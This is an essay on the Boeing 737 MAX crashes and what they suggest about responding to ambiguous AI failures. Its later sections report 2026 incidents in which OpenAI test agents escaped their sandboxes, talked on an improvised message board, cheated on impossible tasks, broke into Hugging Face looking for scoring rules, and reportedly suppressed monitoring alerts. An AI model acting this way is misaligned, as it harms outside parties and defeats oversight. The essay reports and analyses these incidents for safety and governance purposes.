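- **The AOA DISAGREE alert** works on every aircraft.
- **The wiring** for the stabilizer trim meets the separation rules.
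- **Each aircraft** needed a test of its angle-of-attack sensors and a flight without passengers before going back into service.
- **Eight checklists** changed, including those for a runaway stabilizer and unreliable airspeed.
- **Pilots** had to train in a full flight simulator. The sessions covered MCAS, a runaway stabilizer, the manual trim wheel and a false angle-of-attack reading on takeoff.

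The new runaway stabilizer checklist requires pilots to control the aircraft's speed with the thrust levers and relieve the force on the column with the electric trim before they use the cutout switches. The crew of Ethiopian flight 302 had done neither. The FAA had evidently concluded that it was unsafe to leave crews to infer these steps.

The simulator requirement ended Boeing's long effort to avoid one. Unlike the FAA, regulators in Canada and Europe let pilots pull a circuit breaker to stop a false stick-shaker warning. The worldwide grounding had lasted 20 months when the FAA lifted its order, according to Flightradar24, and some countries took longer to lift theirs.

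### The criminal case

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to defer the prosecution for three years. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Of that, $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, $500 million was for the families of the dead, and $243.6 million was a criminal penalty.

The charge against Boeing was narrower than the public debate about the crashes. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements by hiding that MCAS could now act at low speeds. Prosecutors did not charge the company with designing an unsafe system or causing the deaths.

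Prosecutors charged one person, Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot who had asked the FAA to take MCAS out of the manual. They relied partly on messages from November 2016 in which Forkner told a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in the simulator and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". They argued that from then on Forkner knew about the change to MCAS and kept it from the FAA. The defence said that Boeing's engineers had not properly informed him and that the government wanted a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted Forkner of all four remaining fraud charges after deliberating for less than two hours.

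Boeing had admitted to a fraud carried out by two of its technical pilots, but a jury acquitted Forkner, the more senior one, and no individual has gone to prison over the MAX. The acquittal doesn't strictly contradict Boeing's admission, because the jury had to be sure of Forkner's intent beyond reasonable doubt, and the admission was never tested at trial.

The victims' families had not been consulted about the 2021 agreement and challenged it under the Crime Victims' Rights Act. In October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that the law protected them because the fraud had led to the crashes. He reasoned that if the FAA group had known the truth about MCAS, it would have required better training, and the pilots in Indonesia and Ethiopia would have received it.

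O'Connor then decided he could not give the families any remedy. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, recounts in Reason (2026) that an appeals court called their challenge premature in December 2023, trusting the judge to uphold their rights later. On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight over Oregon. The Justice Department found that Boeing had broken its safety commitments, and in July 2024 the company agreed to plead guilty.

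O'Connor rejected that deal in December 2024, partly because of a diversity provision in the process for choosing an independent monitor. Fortune (2025) reported that the rejection helped Boeing by letting it negotiate again under a new administration. In May 2025 the Justice Department dropped the plea and agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation, and safety and quality work.

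O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025, though he disagreed with the department's decision (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*). The families appealed a week later. The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, ruled on 31 March 2026 that the department had not violated the families' rights. Under the ruling, Boeing avoids prosecution as long as it keeps to the 2025 agreement. In April the families asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling lets companies escape review through a "mootness" loophole, in which a court declines to decide because the dispute is already over (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*).

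### The damages trials, and what remains undecided about Lion Air

In November 2021 Boeing reached an agreement with most of the families of the Ethiopian Airlines crash victims. It accepted sole liability for compensating them and acknowledged that it had produced an aircraft in an unsafe condition. In return the families gave up their claims for punitive damages, which punish a defendant for its conduct. Juries would then decide only how much compensation Boeing owed for each death.

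Most families settled before reaching a jury. In November 2025 a Chicago jury made the first award, about $28 million to relatives of Shikha Garg, a consultant to the United Nations. In May 2026 another awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old American. In August a third awarded $29 million to the family of Michael Ryan, an engineer with the UN's World Food Programme, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026). Ryan's widow had insisted on a jury because she did not want to accept money directly from Boeing.

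All three trials concerned the Ethiopian crash. Boeing accepted liability for that crash but not for the Lion Air crash, and it settled nearly all of the Lion Air claims on confidential terms. Boeing has apologised for both crashes and acknowledged the software's role in both, but no jury has weighed that role against the miscalibrated sensor or the crew's mistakes on Lion Air flight 610.

The criminal case covered both crashes. The families' petition, published by Clifford Law (2025), lists the 189 people who died on the Lion Air flight and the 157 who died on the Ethiopian one. O'Connor's 2022 ruling is the nearest thing to a judicial finding on why flight 610 crashed, and it treats a deception by Boeing as one of the causes. But O'Connor was deciding who counted as a victim under a particular law, so he did not have to say whether better maintenance or better flying would also have prevented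 the crash. KNKT's nine factors are consistent with the deception, the maintenance and the flying all having contributed. Only the SEC's case, which also ended in a settlement, dealt with what Boeing had told the public about the Lion Air crew.

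## What the case suggests about a first ambiguous AI failure

Writers on artificial intelligence were citing the 737 MAX by January 2020, while the fleet was still grounded. Most ask how Boeing came to build MCAS and how the FAA approved it, and few ask why the aircraft kept flying for more than four months after the Lion Air crash, even though Boeing and the FAA already suspected the software. That second question matters more for a first AI failure with a disputed cause, because the faulty design is already in use when the failure happens.

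### The MAX as a lesson about design

The simplest lesson from MCAS's reliance on one sensor is that a safety-relevant decision "must never rest on one unvalidated feed", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it. The advice is sound, and Boeing's redesign applied the same rule. The paper discusses MCAS alongside Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes in 2012. Knight had put new code on seven of its eight servers and left an obsolete function on the last one, and nobody acted on 97 automated alerts that morning.

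*Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (Tallam, 2025) treats MCAS and Tesla's Autopilot as cases of partial autonomy. It recommends several sensors, control logic that people can understand, and systems that don't resist human intervention, which AI researchers call corrigibility. It also faults MCAS for being a "static rule-based system" and calls for real-time corrective learning, a recommendation that fits the case badly. Boeing repaired MCAS with more fixed rules, which regulators could test one by one. Regulators would have found it harder to approve software that changed its behaviour in flight.

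AI researchers often call a system aligned if it is trying to do what its designers want. *A real life example of an aligned system*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MCAS was aligned in this sense, since it did what Boeing had built it to do, and that it killed people because its sensor was wrong. Alignment in this sense therefore does not guarantee safety. One reader objected that by this standard a car is an aligned system too. Another objection was that MCAS is not AI, to which the author replied that Boeing could have built it with a neural network.

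The point about definitions holds despite these objections, but the history is wrong. Airliners' sensors had often failed before, and a Boeing engineer had asked about this very weakness in 2015. Yet the author, who was worried about AI safety and writing years after the crashes, still presented them as bad luck, calling the sensor failure a "particularly unlikely scenario" and saying that it was not exactly the designers' fault.

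The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, includes the Lion Air crash. Its entry gives "AI" as the entity presented as the main cause. KNKT had declined to name a main cause, listing nine factors without ranking them. Anyone who counts AI failures from such entries will count flight 610 as a software failure rather than a human one only because of what an editor entered as the main cause.

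### The MAX as a lesson about organisations

Other writers focus on the company and its regulator rather than the sensor. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed comparison. The phrase "normalization of deviance" comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, and describes how people come to accept a practice that breaks safety norms because nothing has gone wrong so far. Engineers had seen erosion in the shuttle's seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the next launch easier to approve.

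Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind this drift and argue that all four are at work in AI companies:

- Pressure to release products puts the burden of proof on whoever urges caution.
- People treat past success as evidence of safety. In AI, this means good benchmark scores and earlier models that caused no disaster.
- Division of labour keeps warnings from reaching the people who decide.
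- Oversight loses its independence. AI companies largely write, run and enforce their own safety policies, which the paper compares to Boeing employees certifying Boeing's aircraft for the FAA.

They acknowledge that the signs they cite, such as revised safety policies and the departures of safety researchers, could also come from organisations that are learning. They propose to distinguish the two by what prompts policy changes. A company that is learning should revise its policies in response to new safety information, while one that is drifting should revise them in response to competitors' actions.

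Their account of the MAX covers its design and certification, and it fits those fairly well. It fits the months between the crashes less well, because normalization explains how people stop seeing a danger, and the FAA saw this one. After the Lion Air crash, the agency declared an unsafe condition and planned a redesign, but judged the risk tolerable until the redesign was ready.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, use the MAX as their example of bad incentives. They write that Boeing pointed regulators to MCAS's good record in a military tanker, although the MAX version differed in important ways. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argues in *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* that one-time shortcuts can become habits, and that AI companies should not regulate themselves. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposes licensing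 independent private regulators under government supervision. The paper suggests that such a regulator would have had a reason to check whether pilots could be trained to handle MCAS. That check would have tested the assumption behind the safety case.

Kroll and colleagues discuss the blaming of operators using other accidents. They use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs an impact. One example is the Uber test car that killed a woman with a bicycle in 2018. The car's software had failed to recognise her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The term fits the Lion Air pilots at least as well, since Boeing had made them the backup for software they had never heard of. Dobbe (2022) nearly makes this connection in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. He lists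 the House committee's findings about Boeing's management and says separately that people often unfairly blame accidents on operator error.

### The argument about response

A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, could understand how managers had missed the design flaw, but asked of the period after the first crash, "what were they thinking?" The reader expected AI companies to do worse, because their failures would be less visible than a plane crash and cause less outrage.

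There is an answer that does not require anyone to be stupid or dishonest. As an argument about AI, it runs as follows:

1. A failure has several real causes, and the AI system is only one of them.
2. The developer knows more about the system than anyone else, and is better off if the main cause lies outside it.
3. A person was formally responsible for catching the system's errors.
4. A cheap interim mitigation exists, such as reminding that person what to do.
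5. So the system stays in use until the failure happens again.

The MAX record strongly supports the premise about several causes. The sensor was miscalibrated, the maintenance log was incomplete, and the crew handled the emergency poorly, so people who pointed to these problems were right about them.

The developer of a failed system may know the most about it and also gain if the failure is blamed on something else. Both were true of Boeing. It knew the most about MCAS, including that one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a similar fault. *Boeing 737 Max* (Stubblefield, 2026) describes this gap in knowledge as common in highly technical industries, where innovation outruns the regulator's expertise and oversight moves into the companies. Boeing also gained from an outside cause, as its share price showed after its statement of 27 November. But the FAA,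 which had no financial stake, also decided to let the fleet fly. Both had approved the aircraft on the assumption that pilots would catch the fault, and that may have been enough to explain the decision. A regulator without a financial stake would therefore not necessarily decide differently from the developer.

A person was formally responsible. Boeing told the American Airlines pilots that the trained pilot was part of the system. The same arrangement is common in AI, where companies call it a "human in the loop". Kroll and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a dangerous combination of medicines, and the nurse who was supposed to check its advice gets the blame. They add that people make poor backups for automation, because someone who is only watching becomes complacent and loses track of the situation. The MAX pilots were at least flying by hand when MCAS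 activated, and they had good reason to pay attention.

The mitigation was also cheap because it required no simulator time. Boeing and the FAA had it in place within nine days of the first crash, and the quick response made it easier to see the problem as under control.

The conclusion still does not follow from these premises. If 99 in 100 crews had coped, as the FAA assumed, the redesign would probably have arrived before another crash. The argument also requires that the mitigation be much weaker than its designers believe and that the next failure come before the repair. Both were true of the MAX. But even if half of all crews would have lost control, the chance of a second crash in those 132 days was only about 44 percent, by the rough calculation given earlier. The premises explain the aircraft's continued service much better than they predict another crash.

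The MAX case is also subject to selection bias. People study it because the failure recurred, and an interim measure that held until the repair arrived would not have led to a congressional investigation. Barkett and colleagues say their own cases show how the dynamics operate, "not how often they end in failure", and the same is true of the MAX.

Nobody tested the checklist on ordinary crews who did not know what was coming. An AI developer that relies on people to catch a known fault could easily run such a test by slipping examples of the fault into their normal work and counting how many they miss. The result would be useful whichever cause deserved most of the blame.

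### Will anyone recognise a warning shot?

In AI safety, a warning shot is a failure serious enough to alert people to a larger danger but small enough to leave time to act. Researchers and campaigners disagree about whether one will happen and what it would achieve.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building an AI far more capable than humans would kill everyone, and they doubt that a warning shot will be clear. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reason that such an AI would not make a clumsy first attempt. An earlier disaster would have to come from a much weaker system, so people could explain it in other ways. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say that the real danger was misuse and that they had to hurry to build better defences.

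Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the COVID pandemic. They think that even a remote chance that a laboratory leak had started it should have been enough to ban the riskiest virus research. Experts could not agree on whether there had been such a leak, and governments did not ban the research. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a disputed cause can justify action before the dispute is settled. The FAA partly accepted this after the Lion Air crash. It acted before KNKT had finished investigating, but it did not stop flights.

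Yudkowsky and Soares present aviation as the opposite of AI. They write that the FAA investigates every crash so thoroughly that it can keep fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours, whereas an AI company retrains its model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. The contrast is fair over decades but less so over a few months, because KNKT finished its careful investigation of flight 610 more than seven months after the Ethiopian crash. The MAX case supports their pessimism about disputed failures better than their praise of aviation does.

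In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) expects confusion by default. Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI that controls intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a bad software update. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has lost interest. She argues that an event can work as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and see what to do next.

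A commenter on her post quotes the writer Gwern, who says that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". After a near miss, people can take the danger seriously or decide it was overblown because nothing bad happened. People could draw either conclusion from the Lion Air flight that landed safely on 28 October, and Boeing's public statement encouraged the reassuring one.

The MAX case supports much of what Elmore says about the public, but public confusion was not the main obstacle. Boeing and the FAA recognised the software's role within days. They fell short on her last condition because they chose to remind pilots as their next step. Teaching people to recognise an AI failure would not by itself prevent a similar response. They would also need to decide beforehand what evidence would make them stop.

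Others see accidents mainly as a source of knowledge. A commenter, dsj, replied to Elmore that an accident gives engineers a real failure to study in detail and try to reproduce, as the NTSB does with air crashes. On this view, safety research can achieve only so much without experience of real use, so the idea of pausing until AI is safe is an illusion. A Fortune article on AI incident reporting argues more mildly that reports let a whole industry learn from one failure, as airlines do.

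The MAX case supports this view, although the learning took two fatal crashes. Boeing and the FAA learned from the first how MCAS could crash an aircraft, but only from the second that the checklist was not enough. A second disaster is not always necessary. *What will be AI's Challenger disaster* (2025) describes how the shuttle stayed grounded for over two years after a single explosion while NASA overhauled its technology and safety culture.

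Some campaigners think governments may act on AI without any disaster. They argue that politicians mostly haven't been paying attention, and will treat AI like a hostile power's weapons once they realise it threatens their own lives. One precedent they offer is nuclear disarmament, which both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted after the Second World War. That precedent is weak because the disarmament talks followed the destruction of two cities and failed. Better evidence comes from the European Union and California, which passed laws on reporting serious AI incidents before any AI disaster on the scale of an airliner crash, though making a company report a failure is a much smaller step than making it withdraw a product.

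*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* takes the opposing view, that people tend not to act without a warning shot. Its author ate pizza several times a week, knowing it was unhealthy, and stopped only after a routine blood test came back with bad results. The example is more hopeful than the claim, because a blood test gives a warning without harming anyone. For the MAX, an unannounced simulator trial could have given a similarly harmless warning.

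### Where the comparison breaks down

Aviation had institutions that AI mostly lacks. KNKT held the flight recorders, and neither Boeing nor Lion Air could decide what it published. After an AI failure, the developer usually holds the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need after an accident involving an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself. The list includes logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. The paper recommends that governments require companies to keep and share this material.

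Such logs could be better evidence than a flight recorder. A developer can keep the exact text of every instruction and reply, whereas KNKT had to infer from a few words and some switch movements what the Lion Air crew were thinking. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes several gaps. Privacy limits what companies can keep, and signs of one failure may be scattered among several companies. Automatic monitoring also misses a lot. The paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

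They also find no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI. Suppose an AI model makes a dangerous error several times in a row, an alert operator stops it, and nobody is hurt, much as happened on the evening flight of 28 October. The EU's AI Act would not require a report, because it defines a serious incident by the harm that results. California's law covers some events before they do harm, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, but it probably would not cover an ordinary malfunction that someone caught in time. Indonesia's aviation rules were stricter, but they still did not produce a warning before the next morning's flight.

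Barkett and colleagues recommend an AI counterpart to the NTSB and anonymous reporting that does not punish the person who reports. Both would help people find causes, but neither would have grounded the MAX, since the NTSB could only make recommendations. The FAA had the power to ground the fleet and enough evidence to justify doing so, but it waited, and an AI regulator with the same power might also wait.

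The software also differs. MCAS was fixed code, so engineers could work out what it would do once they knew the inputs. A trained AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Its developer may be able to reproduce a failure but not explain it, and may not know whether retraining has removed the fault or only made it rarer. Barkett and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether an odd result from an AI system is a warning sign or normal behaviour.

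This difference probably makes the pattern more likely in AI. Boeing always largely understood the mechanism of the MAX fault, yet the head of the FAA defended the delay by saying that the agency had not known the root cause. An AI company could say the same with more justification, and for longer. But the pattern is less likely in AI in one respect, because a developer that has kept the model and the inputs can run the same situation thousands of times and measure how often it goes wrong, which was impossible with flight 610.

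AI systems also operate on a much larger scale than 246 aircraft. Suppose a model handles 100 million conversations a day, and a dangerous fault appears in one of every ten million. That makes ten faults a day. If the people checking its work miss one in 100, they miss a fault about every ten days, or about four during a six-week wait for a repair. A failure rate that sounded reassuring for pilots would therefore be too high here. But the developer would see about 420 faults in those six weeks, and could soon tell whether its checkers really missed only one in 100. For rare and very severe failures, an AI developer would have no more evidence than the FAA, which had two encounters to go on.

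The gravest difference is that people might not survive a second AI failure. After the Ethiopian crash, investigators could establish what had happened and regulators could respond. Barkett and colleagues warn that the consequences of a large enough AI failure may be "neither recoverable nor legible enough to serve as a corrective". The FAA's interim allowance of three expected deaths makes some sense when the worst likely outcome is the loss of one aircraft. A failure that could kill a million people would reach three expected deaths at a probability of three in a million, which nobody could estimate from one or two incidents.

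How much weight this deserves depends on how likely such a failure is. Vasco Grilo, another commenter on Elmore's post, guesses that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is one in ten million. He opposes a global pause in AI development because he expects large benefits from AI and thinks people will overreact to its risks. He says people already mind deaths caused by self-driving cars more than deaths caused by human drivers, which could delay a technology that saves lives. A first ambiguous failure would probably not settle this disagreement, because each side could interpret it to match what it already believed.

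### The optimistic reading

The MAX case also shows that governments can stop a valuable technology quickly. Larcker and Tayan (2024), in *Boeing 737 MAX*, count about 400 aircraft in operation at the time of the grounding and more than 4,000 in production or on order. Within three days of the second crash, regulators had grounded the fleet almost everywhere, and the first to act did not wait for proof that the two crashes had a common cause.

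The 737 MAX was grounded quickly partly because many regulators could act separately. Each could protect the people in its own airspace by banning the plane, and each ban made it harder for the others to hold out. The speed may also have depended on who had died. According to The Air Current, senior US industry officials and safety experts believed that the fleet would have been grounded on the day of the second crash if the two airlines had been Southwest and American.

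But the United States did not ground the MAX until 135 days after the first crash. The optimistic reading applies to a failure that has already happened twice, in a way that outsiders can recognise.

It also depends on how easily a country can keep the danger out. A government can close its airspace to an aircraft. It can also ban an AI model, but the model may keep running on servers abroad, and the ban would not protect the country from a weapon the model helped someone there to make. Airlines could replace a grounded MAX with another type of aircraft that did not have MCAS. If an AI failure came from a training method that all the leading developers used, switching to a competitor's model would not remove the fault, and governments would have to consider restricting all the leading models at once, which would be closer to grounding every airliner.

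## AI incidents of 2026 compared with the Lion Air response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI acknowledged within days that its models had carried out the break-in. Five months earlier, a US missile had hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, during a campaign in which the military used AI to help select targets. What part AI played in the strike, if any, is still disputed.

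### What the agents did, and why

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. To measure the agents' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. Each agent worked in a "sandbox", an environment that was supposed to isolate it from the internet and the other agents.

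*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents got around this isolation and exchanged messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days and that the agents accessed five customer datasets.

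On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents were trying to get the solutions to the test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI's software would score them. Many had been given impossible tasks and had worked out the hidden codes by cheating, but believed that the scoring software would check how they had done it. The software did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

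The difference matters for prevention, because keeping the solutions off the internet would not have stopped agents that were looking for the scoring rules. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still listed the search for solutions as a main cause. It added that the agents had persisted with seemingly impossible tasks, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not applied its public products' safeguards to all its internal tests.

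### The warnings OpenAI already had

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. The table draws on OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know of the board or did not grasp its significance |
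| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the research network | On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Agents overloaded an internal service, and staff found that they had taken control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known weakness |
| 7 July | – | OpenAI restarted its security tests |
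| 8 July | Agents built a new message board and reached the internet again | OpenAI did not detect it |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the tests |

The decision of 27 June is understandable, because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. By 5 July, though, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over part of its own network. It applied a quick technical fix and restarted the tests two days later. This response most closely resembles that of Boeing and the FAA in the months after the Lion Air crash, when they let flights continue with a reminder to pilots.

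The two remedies failed for different reasons. The pilots' checklist addressed the right fault but was too demanding for the crew. OpenAI blocked the route that the agents had used, but they found another. The research model had been in training while the first message board was open, and repairing a server could not undo what the model had learned. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication had become more common during one of its training runs.

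### How OpenAI's response differed from Boeing's

OpenAI publicly named its own models two days after the alert of 19 July. It published its technical report 36 days after that and called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Boeing did not mention MCAS or the redesign in its main public statement on the Lion Air crash, four weeks after the crash.

OpenAI could not shift blame as easily as Boeing. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their records. Nobody had the job of approving each of the agents' actions, so OpenAI had no equivalent of the Lion Air pilots to blame.

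The "warning shot" label also suits OpenAI, because it turns the company's own failure into evidence about AI in general. OpenAI added that other developers' models would soon be as capable. When California sued, a spokesman said the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, which gives the spokesman's argument some support. But the argument does not explain why OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July.

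OpenAI ended all work with the research model on 25 July and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release. A month later, some research was resuming, but the largest planned training run was still on hold. These were bigger steps than Boeing took after the Lion Air crash, when it kept delivering aircraft with the old software.

GPT-5.6 Sol remained available to customers. OpenAI stressed that the public version had safeguards that the test version lacked. After the incident, it measured some of them and found that the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100. The FAA never ran a comparable test of the pilots' checklist. By a crude calculation, a hundredfold drop would still leave seven of the 700 attackers, and a single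 agent had set up the main message board.

OpenAI now also requires automatic monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitors with hindsight, and the next incident may look different. According to California's complaint, the company reported in October that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

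OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts is a clearer improvement. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the test continued by default, as MAX flights in the United States did for three days after the second crash.

### An outside investigation on the developer's terms

OpenAI invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, although nobody required it to. Three researchers spent six days at its offices working with about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credit for the work.

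OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators would cover, agreed on seven questions with them, and could remove non-public information from their report. METR wrote that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions had been removed. The questions were a more serious limit, because all seven concerned the models, their instructions and the test. METR therefore did not examine why OpenAI's staff let the test continue in June or restarted it in July. KNKT had no such restriction, and the first factor it listed was what Boeing and the FAA had assumed about pilots.

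OpenAI itself had requested the question of whether the test contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was fair, and METR found that impossible tasks had driven agents to look for ways to cheat. But it also directed attention to a cause outside OpenAI's models, a test that other researchers had designed.

Unlike KNKT, METR had records too long for three people to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

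State officials had to seek evidence by other means. In August, 15 state attorneys general directed OpenAI to preserve all its material on the intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). California served an investigative subpoena in September and sued on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The warnings in OpenAI's own report support him, but no court has ruled on the claims.

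OpenAI's openness also had a drawback, because Bonta cites the company's own disclosures against it in the lawsuit. METR wrote that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of its decisions when drafting the report. Accident investigations like KNKT's partly avoid this problem because they do not assign liability.

### The strike on the school in Minab

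The missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign. In a letter published in July, 25 senators put the reported toll at no fewer than 175 people, including about 120 children (U.S. Senate, 2026). Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent.

WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports that President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was not certain who was responsible, and then said he would accept the Pentagon's findings. By 11 March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, and the military had opened a formal investigation (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*).

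Most accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. The site had once been part of a naval base. According to press reports that the senators cite, an analyst noted in 2019 that it seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a tool not connected to the targeting database. Similarly, the captain who flew the Lion Air plane the night before it crashed described the trim problem in a report to the airline but not in the maintenance log.

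Officials may also have ignored useful warnings from the targeting software. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting platform had repeatedly prompted users to recheck old intelligence, and that officials disregarded the prompts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Others blame reliance on AI. Senior officials said the Pentagon used Palantir's targeting program, the Maven Smart System, to identify top-priority targets (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, argued in a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline that the speed of AI targeting leaves very little time to check for civilians.

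The US military struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, but that average does not show how long anyone spent checking the school. Senator Kaine (2026), who wrote separately to the defense secretary, referred to "preselected lists of targets", and the 25 senators said the administration had spent weeks planning. The Pentagon therefore probably had time to check the school before the war began. This weakens the argument that the pace of the strikes caused the mistake, although reliance on the software could still have made people less inclined to check.

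Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributes the claim in its title to unnamed sources. It also reports that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Human review is a weak safeguard when the reviewer relies on the same database as the software, because the reviewer will usually repeat the software's error. Similarly, a pilot could not detect a false sensor reading by looking at that sensor's display alone.

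### "A human made that final call"

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). He said the use had not violated company policy in any case, because "a human made that final call, not Claude", as Amnesty International USA quotes him. Palantir's UK head told the BBC that militaries decide how to use such systems. Palantir also says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

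Amodei's answer resembles Boeing's argument that the trained pilot was part of the system. He identified who had authority over the strike but did not say whether that person had current information and enough time to question the target. A strike can satisfy Anthropic's rule even if the human check is too weak to catch an error.

The suppliers may still be right about the cause. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that, contrary to early accounts, a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive role. Yet OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, states that a military AI system, "reportedly Claude", caused the error. The AI Incident Database's *Palantir* page says only that the system was "reportedly implicated". Blaming AI too early has practical consequences here, since replacing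 Claude would not correct an old entry in a targeting database.

The US military, rather than either supplier, controls the evidence that could settle the matter, and even its records may be incomplete. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a military spokesperson, asked about a different strike, said there was "no way of knowing" whether it had relied on AI.

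The military is also investigating itself. Its investigators submitted their findings to US Central Command in April, but an official told CNN that the failures went back years and needed further examination. A Senate committee voted to limit the defense secretary's travel money until the Pentagon released the report. In September, *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, attributed the phrase quoted in its title to officials involved in the investigation. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). By contrast, KNKT released its first facts on the Lion Air crash within 30 days.

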